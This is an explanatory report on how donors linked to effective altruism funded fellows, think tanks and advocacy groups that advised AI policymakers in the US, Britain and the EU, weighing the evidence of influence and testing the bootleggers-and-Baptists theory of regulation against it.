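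Some effective altruists objected that Politico relied on insinuation by describing Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the fellows' jobs and leaving readers to infer that the fellows served the companies. They also thought the article treated the two sides unequally. When Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, Politico wrote that many experts disagreed but gave little of their reasoning. Others in the movement thought it was fair to ask about conflicts of interest, given the investments, the board seat and the marriage that linked Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

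The objection is right about the fellows' conduct, since the article contains no document or witness showing that a fellow promoted a company's interests. But a conflict of interest can exist before anyone acts on it. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, should not hear its case. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, applied that standard when he told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. If Congress applied his rule consistently, it would also have to turn away the health professionals whom the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, has long sent to Capitol Hill. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", which is easier to defend.

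The accusation became stronger as others repeated it. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Politico had quoted critics who suspected concealment, but it had found several of the placements on Horizon's public website.

### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

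Some of the sharpest critics in Politico's reporting were researchers who study the harm AI does now. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has very little attention to spare for technology. "There's a sense that we get one shot", he said. If Congress used that shot on a hypothetical catastrophe, companies could keep selling today's systems without rules that would cost them money now. Raji added that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

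RAND's spokesperson answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. Some Horizon fellows worked on present harms, and Zwetsloot gave the example of auditing AI tools for equity. Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, although Raji considered them badly outmatched.

Later events count against the strongest version of her fear. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes two proposals before Congress in 2026: a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most advanced models, and the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages. Protecting children from chatbots is a present concern, and it still reached the agenda. No one can know whether Congress would have done more about bias or privacy if nobody had funded the warnings of catastrophe.

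### RAND and the executive order

Politico had firmer evidence about RAND. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy granted RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, which RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

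This email links a named person to a specific policy and a known audience, which the reporting on Horizon never does. The email doesn't show that Open Philanthropy requested the plan. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and Alstott may have favoured licensing before the grant.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Senator Ted Cruz summarized the report in a hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. He wrote that Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which requires developers of powerful models to report to the government. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the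 order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023.

The overlap alone is weak evidence, because Alstott had worked in the Biden White House and may have agreed with his former colleagues. But Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the next week. RAND clearly contributed, and the dispute is over how much. Cruz exaggerated when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic but did not run it.

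Accounts of funded advisers in Washington often include a letter from the House Science Committee. On 14 December 2023 three Democrats and three Republicans wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was setting up an AI Safety Institute. The announcement, Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), confirms the date and the six signers and presents the letter as a call for care in funding research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported it the same way. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) put RAND in the headline. The letter is good evidence that both parties doubted the quality of AI safety research and wanted to know how NIST would choose whom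 to fund, but much weaker evidence that Congress had found RAND to be a problem.

### Horizon and chip export controls

In 2025, reporters turned to export controls on advanced chips sold to China, a policy many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned the controls. One had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

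The article also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. National security hawks also favour export controls, so there are other explanations for his interest. Chip export controls are also older than most of the fellowships, since the Biden administration announced the original ones in October 2022. None of the first 15 fellows went to the Commerce Department.

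Horizon told the newspaper that host organisations entirely determine what fellows do. The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken fellows, which supports Horizon's claim not to favour a party. The count doesn't rule out a shared cause, because a donor who cared about only one issue would want allies in both parties.

A follow-up, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), concerned Ben Buchanan, who had far more power than a fellow. While working in the White House, Matheny had recruited him from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. The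 article noted that Anthropic later supported the controls, but the letter it cited dates from 2025, more than two years after the first controls, so it cannot show that the company asked for them. Buchanan said that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

### Eric Schmidt's fellows

Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was copying Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had traced at least 24 fellows in federal agencies to a Federation of American Scientists programme that Schmidt helped fund. His organisation Schmidt Futures could not sponsor fellows under the 1970 law because it was a for-profit company, but the federation, a nonprofit, could. Schmidt Futures said it was just one of 20 contributors to the project.

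Schmidt wanted more government spending on AI and biotechnology, his circle warned against rushing to regulate, and he had investments that such policies could help. One fellow worked on AI and immigration at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which appeared to have contracts with Rebellion Defense, a company in which Schmidt had invested. His personal financial interest was therefore more direct than that of Moskovitz, who had promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. The general counsel of the White House science office, where Schmidt Futures had supported at least two employees' salaries, filed a whistleblower complaint. But the Tech Transparency Project mostly inferred influence from the match between fellows' jobs and Schmidt's interests, as critics do with Horizon.

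Lisa Einstein's case shows the weakness of that inference. Open Philanthropy's grant record lists her as a 2022 fellow at the federal cybersecurity agency. The Tech Transparency Project includes her among the federation's fellows and says she had recently held a Schmidt Futures fellowship. Anyone who measures influence by counting placements could credit hers to either billionaire, though the two wanted different things from the government.

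### What placing staff can prove

A placement proves that a fellow has access. The fellow may see a bill before any lobbyist does and can answer a senator's question immediately. The donor also helps decide who makes a career in the field. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

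It's much harder to show that a fellow changed a decision, because offices choose their fellows. A senator who already plans an AI bill is more likely to want an AI expert, so fellows will tend to work in offices that write AI bills even if they change nothing. A reporter could check for a fellow's influence using drafts that contain the fellow's text, or a record of what the senator wanted before the fellow arrived. Showing that the donor directed the work would take further evidence, such as an instruction to a fellow or a refusal to renew a fellowship because of the fellow's views. Politico and the Examiner published no evidence of that kind about Horizon. That doesn't clear the fellows, since the offices of Blumenthal and Banks, where the question mattered most, did not answer it.

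Congress could depend less on donors by paying for its own experts, which Zwetsloot himself says he would prefer, but it has barely started to do so. Irwin (2026) reported in October 2026, in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign ...*, that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first.

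## Did the same funders shape AI policy in Britain and the European Union?

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had all funded organisations that advised the British government when it took up extreme AI risks in 2023. Those organisations may have helped to turn its attention towards catastrophic risks, but the licensing scheme that two of them explored never became law. Groups with some of the same backers lobbied in Brussels over the EU's AI Act. They wanted a rule that some of their sharpest critics also wanted, and technology companies spent far more on lobbying than these groups did.

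### The people around Rishi Sunak

In its March 2023 AI white paper, the British government described existential risks only as "high impact, low probability". Within six months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had set up a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models and called an international summit on AI safety. On 14 September Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which attributed part of the change to advisers with ties to effective altruism.

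The most important of these advisers were Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford. Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce. He had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to "God-like AI". His known financial ties were investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, was preparing the summit for Sunak. At an EA conference in London in June, he encouraged the audience to join the government or take a secondment there. A government spokesperson said that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

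The money was easier to trace among the taskforce's partners and the experts below them.

| Person or group | Role in 2023 | Funding or tie that Politico reported |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Taskforce partner | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| ARC Evals | Taskforce partner | Its parent body had $3.25 million from the SFF, $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.25 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, which it promised to return |
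| David Krueger, University of Cambridge | Taskforce researcher | $1 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Jess Whittlestone, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | About to join the science department one day a week | The SFF was the centre's main funder |
| Chiara Gerosa | Official supporting the taskforce | Helped to teach a course for BlueDot Impact, which an EA fund supported |

Whittlestone's secondment resembles the Horizon fellowships in Washington, since a donor-funded employer lent an expert to the government. Luke Kemp, who himself worked on existential risk at Cambridge, had told such organisations he had reservations about the practice. "We can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars" with such deep connections, he said.

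The best evidence of an attempt to change policy is a July 2023 paper that explored licences for the most powerful AI models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worked on it with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience then presented it at Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI. RAND's licensing plan in Washington is the same kind of evidence.

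The government denied that EA had shaped its policy and said it had consulted widely. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that the movement worked for AI companies and said many grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said existential risk groups had been petitioning the government for years. He was not sure they had gotten any better at it, but thought the world had gotten worse.

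Belfield had a point about timing. The donors had been giving for years before March 2023, so their grants alone can't explain a change that took a few months. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and the heads of AI companies had direct access to Sunak. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a May 2023 meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. The grants may still explain why trained people and a ready proposal were available once Sunak became interested.

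### What Britain did and did not do

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. A week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak had said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", the New Statesman reported. The magazine called the wording of the summit's declaration "light-touch".

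Before the summit, critics feared that existential risk would dominate it, but according to GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, the programme left a lot of room for other discussions. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had "bought respectability". But the government passed none of the laws its supposed captors wanted, which presumably means they had not captured it.

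Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told Politico that a focus on future "frontier" models gives large AI companies a place in policy discussions, because they build those models. Her criticism fits the outcome better, since a government could accept that focus and still regulate nothing for years. But Sunak also favored restraint because he hoped to attract AI companies' European headquarters to Britain.

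Industry's access continued under Labour. In November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, brought Hassabis to a cabinet meeting, and New Statesman (2026) reports that ministers agreed the government's commitment to AI there. Politico had documented no access as direct for the donors' grantees.

### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job. A general-purpose model, which can write a poem or screen job applications, was hard to fit into that scheme. Legislators had to decide whether the company that built such a model should have duties, or only the companies that put it to a risky use. In late 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the member states' Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to these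 models but postponed the hard questions.

FLI, which wanted the duties, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. NEWS.am described a team of three, including the former Dutch diplomat Mark Brakel, that faced lawmakers' doubts about FLI's ties to Musk and to EA. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists FLI's declared aim as the regulation of general-purpose AI models.

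In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on a law that regulates general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on those that could pose "systemic risk". FLI got the main thing it had asked for, but so did people who did not want to be associated with it. MediaWell records a policy brief, with more than 50 signatories, in which researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and other bodies urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. One of the brief's leaders was Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who has denounced EA's "dangerous brand of AI safety". To credit FLI's money with the result, an accuser would need more specific evidence, such as an amendment that FLI drafted or a legislator who changed position after meeting its staff.

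Companies, by contrast, lobbied for lighter rules. Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* used Commission documents to show that OpenAI sought lighter duties while Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the European start-ups Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha pressed the French and German governments. Cédric O, a former French minister who had influence with President Macron, led Mistral's lobbying.

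The dispute then moved to the code of practice that explains how companies can comply. In its Lobbyregister entry for June 2025, FLI asked that the code require testing by qualified and independent third parties. In a confidential paper, Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code.

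More recent criticism of the safety groups in Europe concerns their ideas and the people they have helped to train. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety research as a sign that fears about superintelligence steer resources, but the size of research grants doesn't show how much influence they have in Brussels. *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) alleges more specifically that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's priorities are increasingly influential there.

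If he is right, this matters because these officials help decide which risks the companies must take seriously. But "links" could mean a past job at a group Moskovitz funded, or attendance at one conference. A unit that works on catastrophic risks would probably also hire from a field that EA donors largely funded, whether or not anyone lobbied for the appointments. To show bias, a critic would need to point to decisions in which the unit neglected a risk the Act told it to address, such as discrimination.

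### The budgets declared in Brussels

Lobbyists declare their own spending in the EU Transparency Register. The latest large count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), uses entries as they stood on 11 May 2026. The 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million spent a total of €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020.

| Organisation | Declared yearly spending on EU lobbying |
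|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more |
| Amazon | €9 million |
| Apple | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €7 million |
| Qualcomm | €4.5 million |
| FLI | €446,619 (2024) |
| The Future Society | None declared (2023) |

The FLI figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which checked it against FLI's statement in the register. The figure covers salaries and a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Meta declared at least 22 times as much. Meta also had the equivalent of 18 full-time lobbyists in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries* (2024), while FLI had about three.

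Technology companies also lobby on privacy, competition, online speech and data centres, so not all of the €73 million went to lobbying on AI. If only 5% did, that would be about €3.7 million, still eight times FLI's figure. Other published totals differ because they count different companies. Euronews (2025) reported €49 million for the ten biggest spenders, and Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time* (2025) gave €151 million for the whole digital industry.

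Nobody can produce an equivalent total for the safety groups, because organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to state a lobbying budget since September 2021. FLI volunteered its figure, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, gave none. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) puts the group's entire 2023 budget at about €2 million. Even if it had spent all of that on EU lobbying, it and FLI together would have spent about a quarter of what Meta did.

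Small groups can still get meetings with commissioners' staff. The Future Society had three about the AI Act between 6 October and 30 November 2023, in the last weeks before the deal. Meta had recorded 223 high-level Commission meetings across all subjects by November 2024.

The register has serious faults. Daniel Freund (2026), a member of the European Parliament, points out that the law does not require registration and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. LobbyControl left out at least 16 organisations that had declared implausibly high budgets, and it suspects some large lobbies of declaring too little. Lobbyists' meetings with officials have become harder to hide, however. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) explains that since December 2024 more than 1,400 Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have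 had to publish the meetings and minutes.

Technology companies also fund think tanks in Brussels. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, the Dutch research group SOMO accepts that each think tank may believe its own analysis, but objects that companies fund those whose analysis supports them. The same objection would apply equally to EA donors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, one of the think tanks SOMO criticised, replied that it has also opposed major technology companies.

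### Which donors the public can see

The EU register gives more information about some nonprofits' donors than the public copy of a US tax return does. The Future Society's EU entry lists five funders and the amount each gave. FLI gave €365,000, or 18% of the budget. DALHAP Investments Limited gave the most, €750,000, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave €377,000. The entry does not name any individual behind those last two contributions.

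Germany's lobby register lists any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of an organization's donations. Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) shows that FLI received about €38.5 million in 2025, nearly all of it from the Lightcone Foundation, but not where that foundation got the money. The same entry reports that FLI spent nothing on lobbying in Germany, although it lists three people who do that work.

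British rules require less disclosure. Charities in England and Wales may campaign for laws that further their charitable purposes, but they may not support a party. They publish accounts but generally don't have to name their donors. The statutory lobbying register covers consultants who approach ministers or top civil servants for clients, not an organisation's own staff. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore had nothing to register when its staff presented the licensing paper at Downing Street, and Politico learned of the presentation from one of the centre's own memos. Some of the funding can still be traced through American funders' published grant lists, which include British recipients.

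### Ted Cruz's letter to the attorney general

On 21 November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about European influence on American AI policy. His main target was GovAI, the British group that had worked on the licensing paper. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), which quotes the letter at length, describes it as a request for an investigation under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department.

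Cruz wrote that GovAI was based in Britain and had only a "shell subsidiary" in the United States. GovAI had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied officials and arranged a conference in San Francisco with the British AI Safety Institute. A federal draft on the misuse of AI models also cited it several times.

These facts could show that GovAI is foreign and does political work, but FARA also requires that somebody act for a foreign principal. Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that GovAI itself should register. If GovAI is the principal, the duty to register falls on whoever represents it in the United States. If GovAI is the agent, Cruz had to show that someone abroad, such as the British government, directed or largely financed its work. He mentioned "research collaborations" with the British institute, but collaboration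 alone does not show that the institute directed GovAI's work.

Cruz blamed European governments rather than billionaires, and the committee's release mentions neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn. He said GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it lists unemployment and inequality among AI's risks, whereas critics on the left usually complain that such groups neglect those problems.

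FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that Cruz asked for any registration documents and for GovAI's correspondence with the Justice Department by 12 December. GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate fully if required. The department did not immediately respond, and there is no clear sign that it opened a case.

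In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden and five other Republicans asked the Justice Department for a similar investigation, this time into influence from China. *Gooden calls for DOJ probe into foreign influence of U.S. AI policy*, published by his office, mentions state propaganda, "foreign-linked nonprofits" and obscure funding, but names none of the nonprofits.

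## Does the theory of bootleggers and Baptists fit AI safety?

The theory fits some of the proposals well, especially government licences for building advanced AI, but it fits the main donors poorly because they don't sell anything that regulation would protect from competition. It appeals to critics of AI safety advocacy because they can accept that the campaigners are sincere and still predict that large companies will profit.

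### Sunday closing laws

The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. To his surprise, people from the affected industries did not always oppose expensive regulations, and some feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted them too because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

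The two groups don't have to conspire, or even meet. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers gain from it. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to get a ban. Bootleggers may also help quietly. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that they spend some of their expected profits on politics.

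Bootleggers support only certain versions of a rule. Baptists might have liked a ban on drinking on Sundays, but the bootleggers would have lost their customers. Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made all new coal-fired power stations, even those burning clean coal, install costly devices called scrubbers to clean the exhaust. This pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, since power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

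A company can even profit from a rule that restricts it. In the early 1990s, protections for the northern spotted owl required the timber company Weyerhaeuser to limit logging on 320,000 acres. But they also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly earnings rose by 81%.

### Why small groups tend to win

Yandle was adding to the work of George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate the article with that idea.

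Stigler thought that an industry with political power would usually rather control who may enter the business than receive a cash subsidy, because the cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

He also tested his theory on the limits that every state set on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where trains carried freight over long distances should have allowed heavier trucks, because trucks threatened the railways less there. Stigler found that pattern. States with more trucks on farms and better roads also allowed heavier loads. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for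 four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler included road quality because the public worried about damage to highways, so even in his own example, the public interest may have had some influence.

An article in ProMarket argues that he "overclaims" when he says that regulation generally serves the industry. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, gave a more moderate version, in which regulators have to balance the demands of several groups and so serve at least part of the public interest.

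Another economist, Mancur Olson, explained why small groups win, according to ProMarket (2021). Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) observes that a small industry often wins a tariff or tax loophole at the expense of millions of people. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year in higher prices and gives the money to three companies. Each company gains $100 million, which easily justifies hiring lobbyists. Hardly anyone will write to a legislator about a dollar, and a customer who did would share the benefit with everyone who did nothing.

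### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He cast people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence as the Baptists. He cast chief executives of AI companies as the bootleggers, because they would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify.

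He predicted that the bootleggers would win, getting a cartel of government-approved AI companies, and that the Baptists would be left wondering what had gone wrong. He compared this to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. Their growth is weak evidence that they captured the law, since they could have grown for other reasons. But Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the cost of complying with Dodd-Frank led many smaller banks to exit.

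Andreessen then stretched the theory by writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, but a researcher on a grant gets the same salary whether or not Congress passes a licensing law, and might even lose her job if the law solved the problem. Baptist ministers also draw salaries, and Yandle did not call them bootleggers for it. A grant may still bias the researcher, but that is a different accusation from profiting from the restriction.

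One of Andreessen's examples is also weak. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of the essay, followed a link that Andreessen gave as an example of people paid to attack AI. He found a project by Stanford researchers who had described many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

### What a $5 million rule does to large and small firms

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue, which supports Andreessen's concern for start-ups. A safety law might require audits, reports and security measures that cost every AI company $5 million a year, whatever its size. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.025%. If both had a 10% profit margin before the law, the start-up's $2 million profit would become a $3 million loss, and the large company would still make $1.995 billion.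 The large company might well support the law, because losing a competitor could be worth more to it than $5 million a year.

Now suppose that legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | None |
| $499 million | 1% | None |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

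The large company loses its advantage over the start-up and now bears a small cost that the start-up avoids. It keeps an advantage over companies just above the threshold, for which the cost is 40 times as large a share of revenue. A company with a 10% profit margin would make $49.9 million on revenue of $499 million. Once it crossed the threshold, it would need revenue of $549 million to make the same profit. Some companies might put off growing, which would give the largest ones a little protection from their nearest rivals.

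An exemption doesn't prove that a law's drafters had good motives. Stigler expected small firms to get favourable terms because they have more political influence than their market share would give them. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. A revenue limit can also exempt the wrong company. A new firm with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales would be exempt even if it was training one of the world's most powerful models.

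Exemptions help start-ups less when the rule requires a licence. A start-up could operate without one until it tried to build a model as powerful as those of the leading companies, and then the regulator could refuse permission. This is close to the control over entry that Stigler described, so proposals to require licences deserve more suspicion than proposals to require reports.

### Testing the predictions

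The theory predicts that large AI companies will support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. Yandle lists clues such as "grandfather" clauses that spare existing producers, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and rules that require a particular technology. In AI, a law might exempt models that are already on sale, or require a safety method that one company has patented. The theory also predicts that the companies will oppose limits on how much AI anyone may build, as bootleggers would have opposed a ban on drinking. Advocates, in turn, are expected to accept terms that favour the companies because they need the companies' support.

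The British licensing paper of July 2023 fits these predictions best. Staff from AI companies worked on it with donor-funded groups, and those staff might all have expected their employers to get licences. Potential bootleggers and Baptists therefore backed the same idea, though this doesn't show what the companies wanted from the paper.

FLI's call for a six-month pause fits the theory badly, because a pause in training the most powerful systems would have hurt the leading companies most. A company that had fallen behind could have gained, but then the bootlegger would be a challenger, not the incumbent Andreessen had in mind.

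The European AI Act also fits the theory poorly. AI companies large and small resisted its duties for general-purpose models, and FLI pressed for outside testing instead of accepting terms that suited the companies. Yandle held that lasting regulation needs support from both bootleggers and Baptists, so someone should have lobbied for these duties in order to profit. The most likely candidates are businesses that buy AI models, which would gain if the law placed more of the burden on the companies that make them. Without evidence that they lobbied for this, the Act seems to have had support from Baptists but not from bootleggers.

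Large AI companies have good commercial reasons to oppose many safety bills. These bills often apply mainly to the most powerful models, so the largest companies bear the cost and get little protection in return. Delays may worry them more than paperwork. If mandatory testing delayed a product that earns $2 billion a year by one month, it would hold up $167 million in sales, more than 30 times the $5 million in the earlier example. Strict liability for accidents could cost far more.

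Someone who agrees with Andreessen could answer that the companies endorse regulation in public and fight only the details that hurt them, as OpenAI did over the AI Act. But if a company's support for a rule and its opposition both confirm the theory, no evidence could count against it. Yandle himself wrote that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. A fairer test, modeled on Stigler's study of trucks, would be to compare many AI bills, estimate what each would cost large and small companies, and check whether the large companies consistently supported the bills that would hurt their smaller rivals more.

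### Donors without a product

Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of the money for AI safety, but Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures don't sell AI models, so a licensing rule that kept start-ups out of the market would not bring them customers. Olson warned that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which he defined as those that speak for people other than their supporters. Longtermists who campaign for future generations fit that definition closely.

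Olson also had difficulty explaining real religious campaigners. An economist could describe the Anti-Saloon League, which fought the alcohol trade, as a by-product of the Protestant churches that supported it. Olson thought this was logically correct but missed much of what motivates religious people.

His theory does help to explain why so few people pay for AI safety. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so each person has a reason to leave the cost to somebody else. Olson (2008) showed in a dictionary entry, *collective action*, that whoever wants a shared benefit most may pay for it while the others contribute nothing. A billionaire who is unusually afraid of human extinction fits that description even without owning a company that would gain. We would therefore expect the concentration of money that critics find suspicious even if the few donors were sincere.

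The theory fits better when a donor has held shares in an AI company, as Tallinn and Moskovitz have. A licensing requirement that kept out Anthropic's competitors could raise the value of Anthropic shares, but a limit on the speed of AI development would probably lower it. Tallinn supports speed limits, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect an investment. He also supports certification of data centres, which could favour companies that can afford it.

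Bootleggers can also pay Baptists directly. Yandle's reading list includes J. F. Shogren's 1990 article *The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers*. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action resembles this arrangement more than any grant from Good Ventures does, but only if the rules the group supports would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

### Good rules and interested supporters

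A rule can fit the theory perfectly and still be good. Bootleggers could profit from Sunday closing whether it reduced drunkenness or just moved it to other premises. Peltzman's example, according to Conversable Economist, is the requirement that drug companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Large companies can bear the cost much more easily than small innovators, yet the requirement may still be good for public health on balance. To judge an AI rule, legislators would have to compare the harm it prevents with all its drawbacks, including lost competition. The theory helps them find details they could change, such as an exemption for existing models, without giving up the rule.

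Andreessen accepts part of this. He writes that identifying people and attacking their motives is not enough, and that their arguments should be judged on their merits. He also concedes that the Baptists may be right.

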